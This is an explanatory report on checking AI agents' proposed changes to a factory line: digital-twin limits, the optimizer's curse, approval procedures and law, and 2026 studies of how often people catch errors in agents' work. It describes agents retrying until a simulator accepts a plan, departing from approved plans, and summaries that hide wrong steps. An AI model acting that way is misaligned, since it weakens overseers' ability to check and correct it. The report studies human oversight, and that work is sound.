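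Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a twin "interventionally correct" if it gives the real distribution of outcomes for every starting state and every sequence of actions. They show that no one can confirm this from records alone without strong assumptions, such as that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Without such assumptions, people can only use records to show that a twin is wrong in particular cases.

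Their test extends a result by the economist Charles Manski. For example, suppose 80 percent of past shifts ran station 2 at 13 seconds, and 95 percent of those met their production target. Nobody knows how many of the other 20 percent of shifts would have met it at that speed. If every shift had run at 13 seconds, then, somewhere between 76 percent (0.80 × 0.95) and 96 percent would have met the target. A twin that predicts 99 percent is wrong, but nobody can tell from the records whether a twin that predicts 80 percent is more accurate than one that predicts 95.

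No past shift has run station 2 at 10 seconds, so the limits for that setting are 0 and 100 percent, and the records can't rule out any prediction. Cornish and colleagues applied their method to a model of human physiology, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, but the logic is the same for a production line.

### Picking the plan that the twin overrates

These errors do more harm when an optimiser or AI agent searches through many plans, because it tends to pick plans that look better in the twin than they really are. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Even if the estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than predicted.

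Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the plan with the highest estimate (the winner) with the plan that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best plan's does, and the best plan's overstatement is zero on average.

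The size of the effect depends on the number of plans. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the twin's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation *s*. Smith and Winkler calculated the average overstatement for up to ten plans, and the same calculation extends to larger numbers:

| Plans compared | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
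| 10 | 1.5*s* |
| 100 | 2.5*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* |

If 100 plans would each really give 320 parts an hour and *s* is 10, the winner's predicted output is about 345, which is 25 too high. Rerunning the winner with fresh random numbers removes the part of this error that comes from lucky simulation runs, but not the part that comes from errors in the model, because the fresh runs use the same model.

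The overstatement is largest when the plans are equally good. It shrinks when some plans are clearly better, because the search is more likely to pick a plan for being better. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises their figures for three options after a mistake in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54*s*, not 0.22*s*. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21*s*, not 0.05*s*.

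When all plans share an error, their ranking can still be correct. For example, if the twin assumes that station 3 takes 11 seconds when it takes 13, it may overstate every plan's results by a similar amount. Choosing among the plans then adds less error. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement from choosing is half the figure in the table, and the shared error is added to it.

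An agent that retries until the simulation accepts a plan also gives the simulation more chances to accept a bad one. If the simulation wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad plans, it has a 26 percent chance of accepting at least one of six independent bad plans.

### When a robot learns from a faulty simulator

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) studies the same problem in robotics, where software learns a control policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into commands, by trial and error in a simulator. The software improves the policy's score in any way the simulator allows, including ways that depend on the simulator's mistakes.

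They call the resulting overstatement the simulation optimization bias. Let θ be the settings of the policy and J(θ) its average score over all plausible versions of the simulator. Ĵ(θ) is its average over the *n* versions used in training. The bias is

b = E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all settings θ, and E is the average over possible sets of *n* versions. Training on more versions reduces the bias. The definition is narrower than it may seem, since it doesn't count a fault that every version shares.

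Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two laboratory devices, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single model solved both tasks in simulation. Each policy then had 40 trials on the physical ball device and 10 on the pole device. The policies trained on a single model failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Policies trained on many versions of the model, with different masses, friction and delays, mostly succeeded.

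The result shows that a policy can score well in simulation and be useless on hardware, but it doesn't show how much selection contributed to the failure. Muratore and colleagues suspect that a wrong friction value caused the failures with the ball. An error like that might have made a policy fail even if nobody had optimised it.

### Replaying past changes

Engineers can check whether the twin would have predicted the effects of earlier changes. They restore the twin as it was before a past change, give it only the data available at the time, and compare its prediction with what happened. They should compare the size of the effect as well as the final output, because a twin can get the output roughly right by predicting no change.

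Replay can expose errors that cancel each other out, and it is most informative when the past change resembles the proposed one. In the single-queue example, suppose arrivals once rose by 20 percent. The real system's mean time would have gone from 1 minute to 1.25, while the wrong model would have predicted 1.43. But if the only past change was a machine that became 20 percent faster, the real mean time would have been 0.71 minutes and the model would have predicted 0.67, so the model would have looked sound.

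The main burden is record-keeping. The plant needs old versions of the twin, the starting state of the line, data from before and after each change, and a record of what else changed at the time. If a new worker joined station 3 in the same week that station 1 got a new motor, the plant can't tell from the records which of them raised output.

Most plants will have few suitable changes to replay. If a twin correctly predicts the results of eight out of eight past changes, its true failure rate could be as high as 31 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. People also chose to make those eight changes, probably because they expected them to work, but an AI agent may propose something that nobody at the plant would have tried.

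### Varying uncertain parameters

Engineers can also test a plan on many versions of the twin, each with different values for whatever they haven't measured accurately. For the gripper, they might try friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.7. The 10-second cycle needs a coefficient of at least 0.47, so if the values are evenly spread, the cover slips in about 23 percent of versions. An 11-second cycle needs only 0.39, so the cover doesn't slip in any of them. Since station 3 already takes 11 seconds, the slower cycle would give almost the same output.

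The result depends on the range of coefficients the engineers try. If they had tried only 0.5 to 0.7, the 10-second cycle would have passed every time, even though the true coefficient is 0.4. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which assumes that the real system lies within the range of simulated versions. Nobody can guarantee that. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, notes that researchers rarely discuss how they choose what to vary, although the details are crucial.

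Varying each parameter separately can miss combinations that matter. For the single queue, engineers could instead simulate the change with every pair of arrival and service rates that fits the records. The pairs 0.8 and 1.8, 1 and 2, and 1.5 and 2.5 all give 1 minute now. With 60 percent more arrivals, they give 1.9, 2.5 and 10 minutes. This range is more useful than a single prediction because it shows that the records aren't enough to settle the question. Dadgostari and Nazemi likewise recommend working out the range of possible answers when the data can't determine a single one.

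The main drawback of varying the model is the computing time it takes. Muratore and colleagues' method repeats the training many times to compare policies with each other. A plan that works across a wide range of conditions may also perform less well under the most likely ones. And variation can't add something the model leaves out, such as the operator who straightens covers.

### Penalising uncertain plans

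Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar plans usually achieve. If plans of this kind have a mean true value *m* and a standard deviation τ, the adjusted estimate is

m + w × (estimate − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose *m* is 320 parts an hour, τ is 5 and *s* is 10. Then *w* is 0.2, and an estimate of 345 becomes 325. If the assumptions are right, the winner's adjusted estimate is correct on average. When *s* is the same for every plan, the adjustment doesn't change which plan wins, but it may change whether that plan is worth adopting. A new motor that would pay for itself at 345 parts an hour may not at 325.

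The difficulty is finding *m* and τ, as Ben-Haim points out. A plant that has made only a few similar changes has little to base them on. He proposes a different rule that needs a minimum acceptable result and a rough measure of each plan's uncertainty. The score is

(estimate − minimum) / uncertainty.

Suppose the twin estimates 345 for plan A, with an uncertainty of 20, and 335 for plan B, with an uncertainty of 5. If the plant needs at least 320, plan A scores 1.25 and plan B scores 3, so the rule selects B. If the plant needed 340, the rule would select A, because only A's estimate is high enough.

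Both approaches can reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. They also work only if the uncertainty estimate includes the model's own errors. A discrete-event simulation of the three-station line represents the arm only as a delay, so its results vary no more from run to run with station 2 at 10 seconds than at 14. An engineer who estimated uncertainty from that variation would apply no extra penalty to the untested speed. It is safer to base the estimate on past prediction errors and increase it for settings outside the range where anyone has checked the twin.

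### Small physical trials

A trial on the physical line provides data that simulation can't. It takes up production time and may damage parts, and the plant has to limit what can go wrong during the trial.

Small trials can miss problems that appear only with a large change. If the gripper's true limit is 1.7 times the present force, a trial at 11 seconds succeeds because it needs only 1.62 times the present force, but at 10 seconds the cover slips. Similarly, if the line's true rates are 1.5 and 2.5 but the twin uses 1 and 2, then with 10 percent more arrivals the twin predicts a mean of 1.11 minutes and the actual mean is 1.18. A ten-hour average can vary by more than this difference by chance, so the trial would probably look like a success. With 60 percent more arrivals, the actual mean is four times the prediction.

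Short trials also miss rare faults. If the faster arm drops one cover in 1,000, a trial of 300 parts has a 74 percent chance of showing no drops. At 327 parts an hour, that fault would cause about two or three drops in every eight-hour shift. A one-hour trial with fresh pads also can't show how the gripper will behave once the pads wear.

Measuring the uncertain quantity directly may take less work and be more informative. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that, in some linear systems, an experiment designed to answer one question needs less information than identifying the whole model. At station 2, an engineer could pull on a gripped cover with a force gauge, without running the arm. If the cover slips at 1.7 times the present force, the 10-second cycle is too fast. This conclusion still depends on the assumption that force grows with the square of speed, and the test doesn't check whether the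 arm would hit the guard.

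## What an approver must decide, and the time available

Simulation runs and small trials provide evidence about a proposed change, but at most plants a person decides whether that evidence is good enough. A small change may need approval from only one production engineer, while a change that affects safety may need signatures from several departments.

### What the approver receives and signs

For the faster arm at station 2, the approver might receive:

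- a description of the change, including which values or lines of code will be different, on which controller, and why
- the simulation report, with the predicted gain and the conditions in which the twin is valid
- a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what protects people
- a rollback plan, which explains how to restore the old program, who would do it and what would make them do it.

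By signing, the approver confirms that they have the authority to allow the change and that they consider the evidence good enough. They don't guarantee that the line will make 327 parts an hour.

The signature also applies only to the version in the documents. If an AI agent later cuts the cycle from 10 seconds to 9.5, the force on the cover rises by another 11 percent, and the proposal needs a new signature. A plant can enforce this by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved program and loading only a file that matches it.

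### Management of change in chemical plants

Management of change is a written procedure for reviewing and authorising changes before anyone makes them. US law requires it at plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals, under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR). The standard applies, for example, to a process with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid in one place. It wouldn't cover the three-station line, but its procedure would suit a line like that.

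Before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer's procedure must address five matters:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will take or last
- who has to authorise it.

The exception is a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification. At station 2, new gripper pads of the specified material would be a replacement in kind, but pads of a different rubber would be a change.

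The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process. If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, such as the highest safe temperature, the employer must update the record. Such a change also requires a safety review before start-up to confirm that the equipment matches its design and that procedures and training are ready.

An appendix to the standard gives guidance on this and counts "computer program revisions" as changes, along with changes to alarms and interlocks, which automatically stop equipment from acting in unsafe conditions. Operators may adjust a process within its established limits, but going outside those limits requires review and approval. If a plant applied the same rule to station 2 and set its limits at 13 and 15 seconds, an operator could choose 14 seconds without a signature but would need one for 10.

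The appendix warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent, so it recommends a time limit for each change. It also suggests that a checklist and one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

The eCFR text specifies neither who must sign nor a minimum time for the review. Process plants with automatic safety shutdown systems also use IEC 61511, an international standard with its own requirements for modifying those systems.

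### The questions a check must answer

A signature shows that someone approved a change, but not what they checked. The table divides a check of the station 2 proposal into five questions. The times are invented and cover only reading the documents.

| Question | What the documents can show | What may need a visit or another simulation run | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal right? | Whether orders justify more output | Whether the line has a more urgent problem | 2 |
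| Are the steps right? | How the new program differs from the old one | Whether the programs work together, and whether the controller still has the old version | 6 |
| Does the twin cover these conditions? | Whether 10 seconds is within its valid range | Whether the cover slips at 10 seconds | 3 |
| What happens if the plan fails? | Which faults the engineers considered | Where people stand, and what other faults would do | 5 |
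| Can it be undone? | Whether the plant has a rollback plan and a saved program | Whether restoring the program works | 4 |

A simulation can't show whether the goal is right, because someone chose the goal before running the simulation. If the plant has orders for only 240 parts an hour and the line already makes 257, a faster arm would add wear for no benefit. A report on the arm might not mention the orders, but the approver can find them in the order book.

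A plan's steps can be wrong even if each line of code is correct. For example, someone has to shorten the conveyor's 12-second sensor timer before the arm speeds up. If the proposal changes only the arm's program, comparing the old and new versions won't reveal the missing timer change, but a virtual commissioning run with both programs would. The approver also needs to know that nobody has edited the program since the agent read it, which someone can check on the controller.

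The validity report quickly shows that 10 seconds is outside the twin's range, but not whether the arm would work at that speed. To find out, the approver could ask for more simulation runs or a force-gauge test of the gripper.

The consequences of a failure depend partly on details the documents may leave out. A cover that drops inside the safety guard may be the only loss. If the arm throws it through a gap in the guard, it could hit the operator who straightens covers beside station 3. That work isn't in the written procedure, so the approver may learn about it only by visiting the line.

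Undoing the change may take more than restoring one setting. If the engineers shortened the conveyor's timer to 8 seconds, they also have to restore it to 12 seconds when the arm returns to 14 seconds, or the conveyor may respond to false signals again. A schedule based on 327 parts an hour would also have to change. A rollback also can't undo physical harm the change has already caused, such as a cracked housing or an injured hand.

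Approvers can save time by first asking the questions most likely to rule out a proposal. An approver who starts by checking the twin's range can send this one back after three minutes, instead of finding the problem after 20.

### Forty proposals in one shift

Suppose an AI agent sends 40 proposals in each shift, and the approver has 120 minutes to review them. That is 3 minutes each, about enough to compare a proposal with the twin's valid range. If a full check takes 20 minutes, the approver can complete

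120 / 20 = 6

of the 40. Checking them all would take 800 minutes, or seven approvers with two hours each.

If the other 34 proposals wait each shift, 170 will be waiting after five shifts. Even if the agent then stopped making proposals, the approver would need another 29 shifts to clear them, and by then the line may have changed since the simulations. If the approver instead signs the 34 without checking them, the plant will have a record of 40 approvals, but the approver will have checked only 15 percent of the proposals.

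Batching can help when proposals have something in common. Suppose the 40 proposals form eight groups of five, and each group needs 20 minutes of shared checking plus 2 minutes for each proposal. Each group then takes 30 minutes, so the approver can check four groups, or 20 proposals, in the time available.

Batching changes makes some errors harder to find, because five changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together. If each change has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious fault, a group of five has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one. If a plant deploys all five at once and output falls, engineers may also have trouble finding the cause.

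With risk ranking, the approver fully checks the proposals that seem most dangerous. If the approver spends one minute ranking each of the 40, only 80 minutes remain, enough for four full checks instead of six. To cover as many faulty proposals as six random checks would, those four must be at least 1.5 times as likely to be faulty as the average proposal. Fixed rules could do the ranking without using the approver's time, for example by putting a proposal near the top if it exceeds the twin's valid range or changes an interlock. An agent that ranks its own proposals may miss the same risks it missed when writing them.

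The minor changes still need some review. If 34 of the 40 changes are minor and a checklist takes 2 minutes for each, reviewing them takes 68 minutes. The remaining 52 minutes are enough to review two of the six major changes.

Two approvers can divide the proposals and fully check 12, or both check the same six. If each finds half of the faults in the proposals they check, and their mistakes are independent, together they find 75 percent of the faults in the same six. But if faults are equally common in all the proposals, dividing the work finds a third more faults in total, because it covers twice as many proposals. Checking twice makes more sense for the few most dangerous changes, though two people who rely on the same simulation report may miss the same fault.

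| Arrangement | Result for 40 proposals |
|---|---|
| One approver, no ranking | 6 full checks |
| One approver, groups of five | 20 checked in groups |
| One approver, one minute each for ranking | 4 full checks |
| One approver, checklist for 34 minor changes | 34 checklists and 2 full checks |
| Two approvers, work divided | 12 full checks |
| Two approvers, both check the same proposals | 6 double checks |

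Two approvers could handle the whole load by combining some of these methods. Checklists for 34 minor changes and full checks of six major ones take 188 of their 240 minutes, which leaves 52 for visits to the line. This works only if the 34 changes are in fact minor. At station 2, a checklist might classify the new arm speed as minor because it changes only one number.

### A software company whose output outgrew its reviewers

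The best measurements of this problem come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are merged into the shared code. The data include 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

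Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by automated AI tools | about 19% | about 84% |
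| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that passed without any comment from a human reviewer grew about fourfold. In some of these cases, a reviewer may have checked the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

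The decline in human review had no visible effect on the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones, which fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after one of their AI-written changes joined the shared code. Some of the earlier human review may have added little, or automated review may have replaced it well enough. People wrote about 9 percent more comments on changes labelled as AI-written than on others by the same developer, allowing for size, and took about 20 percent longer to finish reviewing them.

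He et al. interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out other harms. Their measures miss incidents, code that has become harder to maintain, and defects that nobody has noticed or fixed yet. The share of reversals can also look small because the total has grown. The company gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had many newer code repositories, so its output may have grown more than it would elsewhere.

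For a factory, the change in reviewers' behaviour is more relevant than the exact percentages. Developers can often restore old code quickly, but a plant can't undo the damage from a machine collision, so a low rate of reversals is less reassuring there. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Both would also make sense in a plant.

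### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act as requiring overseers to be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, avoid relying too much on the system, and override or reverse what it does.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention as they approve one request after another. They argue from earlier research and report no experiment of their own, but their objection applies to the approver with three minutes per proposal.

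The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but sets new dates. It also moves machinery out of the group of products to which Article 14 applies directly:

| High-risk AI system | Source of the oversight requirement | Date |
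|---|---|---|
| One of the uses listed in the Act, such as a safety component in electricity supply | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component in certain other products, such as pressure equipment | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| A safety component in machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation is the EU's main law on machine safety. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it that reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle be able to avoid a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission has not yet adopted these requirements, so their exact wording for machinery has not been settled.

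Many agents that propose production changes may not count as high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

An agent that only changes the order of jobs at station 2 would probably not be a safety component. One that sets the arm's speed might be, if a wrong speed could injure someone. It's less clear how the rule applies when an approver has to accept the speed first. Under the product rules, even a safety component is high-risk only if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

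The AI Act's requirements may also not apply to existing systems. In most cases, they apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly.

### Official guidance for industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more specific advice on approving AI proposals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies in seven countries, including the United States. The advice is voluntary and is meant for operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

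CISA advises operators to put AI recommendations through their existing change management process. It is more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices, and recommends limiting such control when no human is in the loop. If AI updates control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

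CISA recommends testing AI systems away from the production system first, then moving to more realistic tests, including hardware-in-the-loop, as the systems mature. It also recommends that operators be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails, and that they log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of human users. Separate identities would let a plant distinguish an agent's proposal from an engineer's.

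The guidance says that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety (the physical safety of people and property around the equipment). It recommends training staff to check AI outputs by other means, such as their own senses or separate temperature and vibration sensors. For many proposals, such checks would require a visit to the line, which the 20-minute document review doesn't include.

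## How well people find errors in plans proposed by AI agents

An approver with plenty of time can still miss an error. Four experiments published in 2026 tested this by giving people an AI agent's work containing a known mistake and recording whether they noticed it. All four involved software or office work. There seems to be no similar experiment on factory changes, so the results apply to station 2 only by analogy.

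### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

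Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue, a form of habituation, could explain that fall. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

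Anthropic published the figures to justify a product change that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to want people to score low. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer responsible for a real production line. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a new program for a robot arm would seem to be such a change.

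The experiment resembles a plant where an agent asks permission for each small step. An approver who gets 40 proposals a shift, with one prompt for each, would need more than a shift to reach 50 prompts. But if each proposal involves 12 controller changes and the agent asks about every one, the approver gets 480 prompts a shift.

### Rejection rates and detection rates

In ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of Claude Code's requests to run a single command, but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be right, but rejection rates don't measure how many errors people find.

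Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad requests that people reject, and *f* the share of good requests that they reject. The rejection rate is

r = bd + (1 − b)f.

The rejection rate *r* alone doesn't determine the detection rate *d*. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who rejects every dangerous command and 2.9 percent of the harmless ones has a rejection rate of 3 percent, the same as a user who approves every dangerous command and rejects 3 percent of the harmless ones.

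The share of plans people reject doesn't show how well they find errors. If one plan in ten contains a serious error, a rejection rate of 39 percent could mean that people reject 90 percent of the bad plans and a third of the good ones, or that they reject none of the bad plans and 43 percent of the good ones. People often reject a sound plan because it isn't what they wanted, or because reading it gave them a better idea.

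The experiment with the testers comes much closer to measuring detection, because the command was known to be dangerous. Some refusals may still have been accidental. If the testers rejected 3 percent of all commands regardless of content, as ordinary users do, their true detection rate was about 11 percent, and about 2 percent after 50 prompts.

Asking for approval of a whole plan still makes sense. If an agent forgets to change the conveyor's timer at station 2, none of its individual commands will look wrong, but an approver who reads the whole plan might notice the missing step. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

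Being asked to approve commands one at a time also encourages people to turn the prompts off. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

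### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a task that is more like approving a change to control code. A coding agent wrote six short functions for each of 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python. Two functions were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements but passed the tests. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

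Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

In one task, which could have come from a factory, the function had to read a log and report each machine's current status. The agent's version kept the first reading for each machine instead of the latest. If station 3 was running at 10:00 and jammed at 10:05, the function would report it as running. Only 4 of 12 participants fixed this. On the other tasks, the share who fixed the defect ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12, so the overall 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

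Most participants did check the code, and the researchers traced how far each check got:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two other cases, participants fixed the defect by reading and editing the code, without a targeted test. The largest loss is between the second and third rows. In 23 cases, participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

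One function, for instance, had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either. A test with a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would reveal it, because the function would return 50 instead of zero. At station 2, a virtual commissioning run with parts still 14 seconds apart is like rerunning the example, and it doesn't expose the problem with the conveyor's timer.

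Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference suggests that an approver with three minutes per proposal has little chance of finding this kind of error. It doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough for participants who missed the defect, because some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

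Dissanayake and colleagues also asked how thoroughly participants had checked each piece of code, and the answers were more useful than the confidence ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, for the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate successes from failures either, so a plant couldn't rely on sensors to detect when an approver has stopped paying attention.

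The functions were short and the tasks lasted minutes, while a change to a production line may involve several programs that affect each other. An engineer who has worked on the line for years would know more about it than these participants knew about their tasks. But the participants had clear written requirements and could test the code freely, which isn't always true on a shop floor.

### Questions that make people think about a plan

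A plant might try to improve reviews by making the approver answer a question before signing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Each person did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, an AI system supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, which the draft repeated: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

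One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it wrote that step. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither. The participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error.

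For the arm at station 2, an assumptions question might be "What does this step take for granted about the covers?" A good answer is that they are dry enough for the gripper to hold. A what-if question might be "What happens if the arm speeds up but the conveyor's timer stays the same?" The what-if question is more useful, but only because its writer already suspected the timer.

Overreliance, here meaning accepting a plan with an error in it, was lowest among people who answered questions about assumptions and highest among those who answered what-if questions. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. The significance test also seems to have treated 285 judgments by 95 people as independent,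 which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

The results for accuracy are harder to interpret. Accuracy counts correct judgments on all five tasks, including the two without errors. Ghosh and colleagues first compared the groups directly. They then used a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that each person made several judgments and that people and tasks differ. The second analysis reversed the order:

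| Questions answered | Rank in the direct comparison | Accuracy in the mixed-effects model | 100% minus that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent. The model may have counted mistakes as successes, because subtracting each figure from 100 gives the original order (last column). The results for the tasks are also reversed. In the direct comparison, people were less accurate on plans with errors, but in the model they were more accurate on them. This explanation is a guess, and unless the researchers confirm it, the claim that questions about assumptions make people more accurate is too uncertain to rely on.

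According to the abstract, participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but the difference in ratings between the two kinds of question wasn't significant. Participants rated answering both kinds higher, although that group did no better than the assumptions group. If a plant chose its review questions by asking approvers which they liked, it could therefore end up with a longer form that doesn't help them find more errors.

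In separate interviews, five of the 12 participants went to the finished draft first and paid less attention to the plan. Either kind of question led these readers back to the plan, and often to the source documents. One participant had skimmed the draft without knowing where to start, but when asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information the task hadn't supplied.

This is the only one of the four experiments in which people judged multi-step plans, so it is the closest in form to approving a plan for a production line. But the participants saw the finished draft alongside the plan, whereas an approver at a plant has to decide before the change takes effect. Errors in writing are also partly a matter of taste, and an essay can't be tested in a simulator the way a control change can.

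### A clearer display of what the agent did

The approver's other source of evidence is a report of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, of an agent that looks things up on the web. The agent's standard display lists every action it took, with summaries and screenshots.

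In the first study, participants used the standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed the estimate but still didn't get the right answer.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Several participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but a flowchart of sensible steps doesn't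 show whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these counts:

| | Standard display | New display |
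|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The sample is very small. The 95 percent interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

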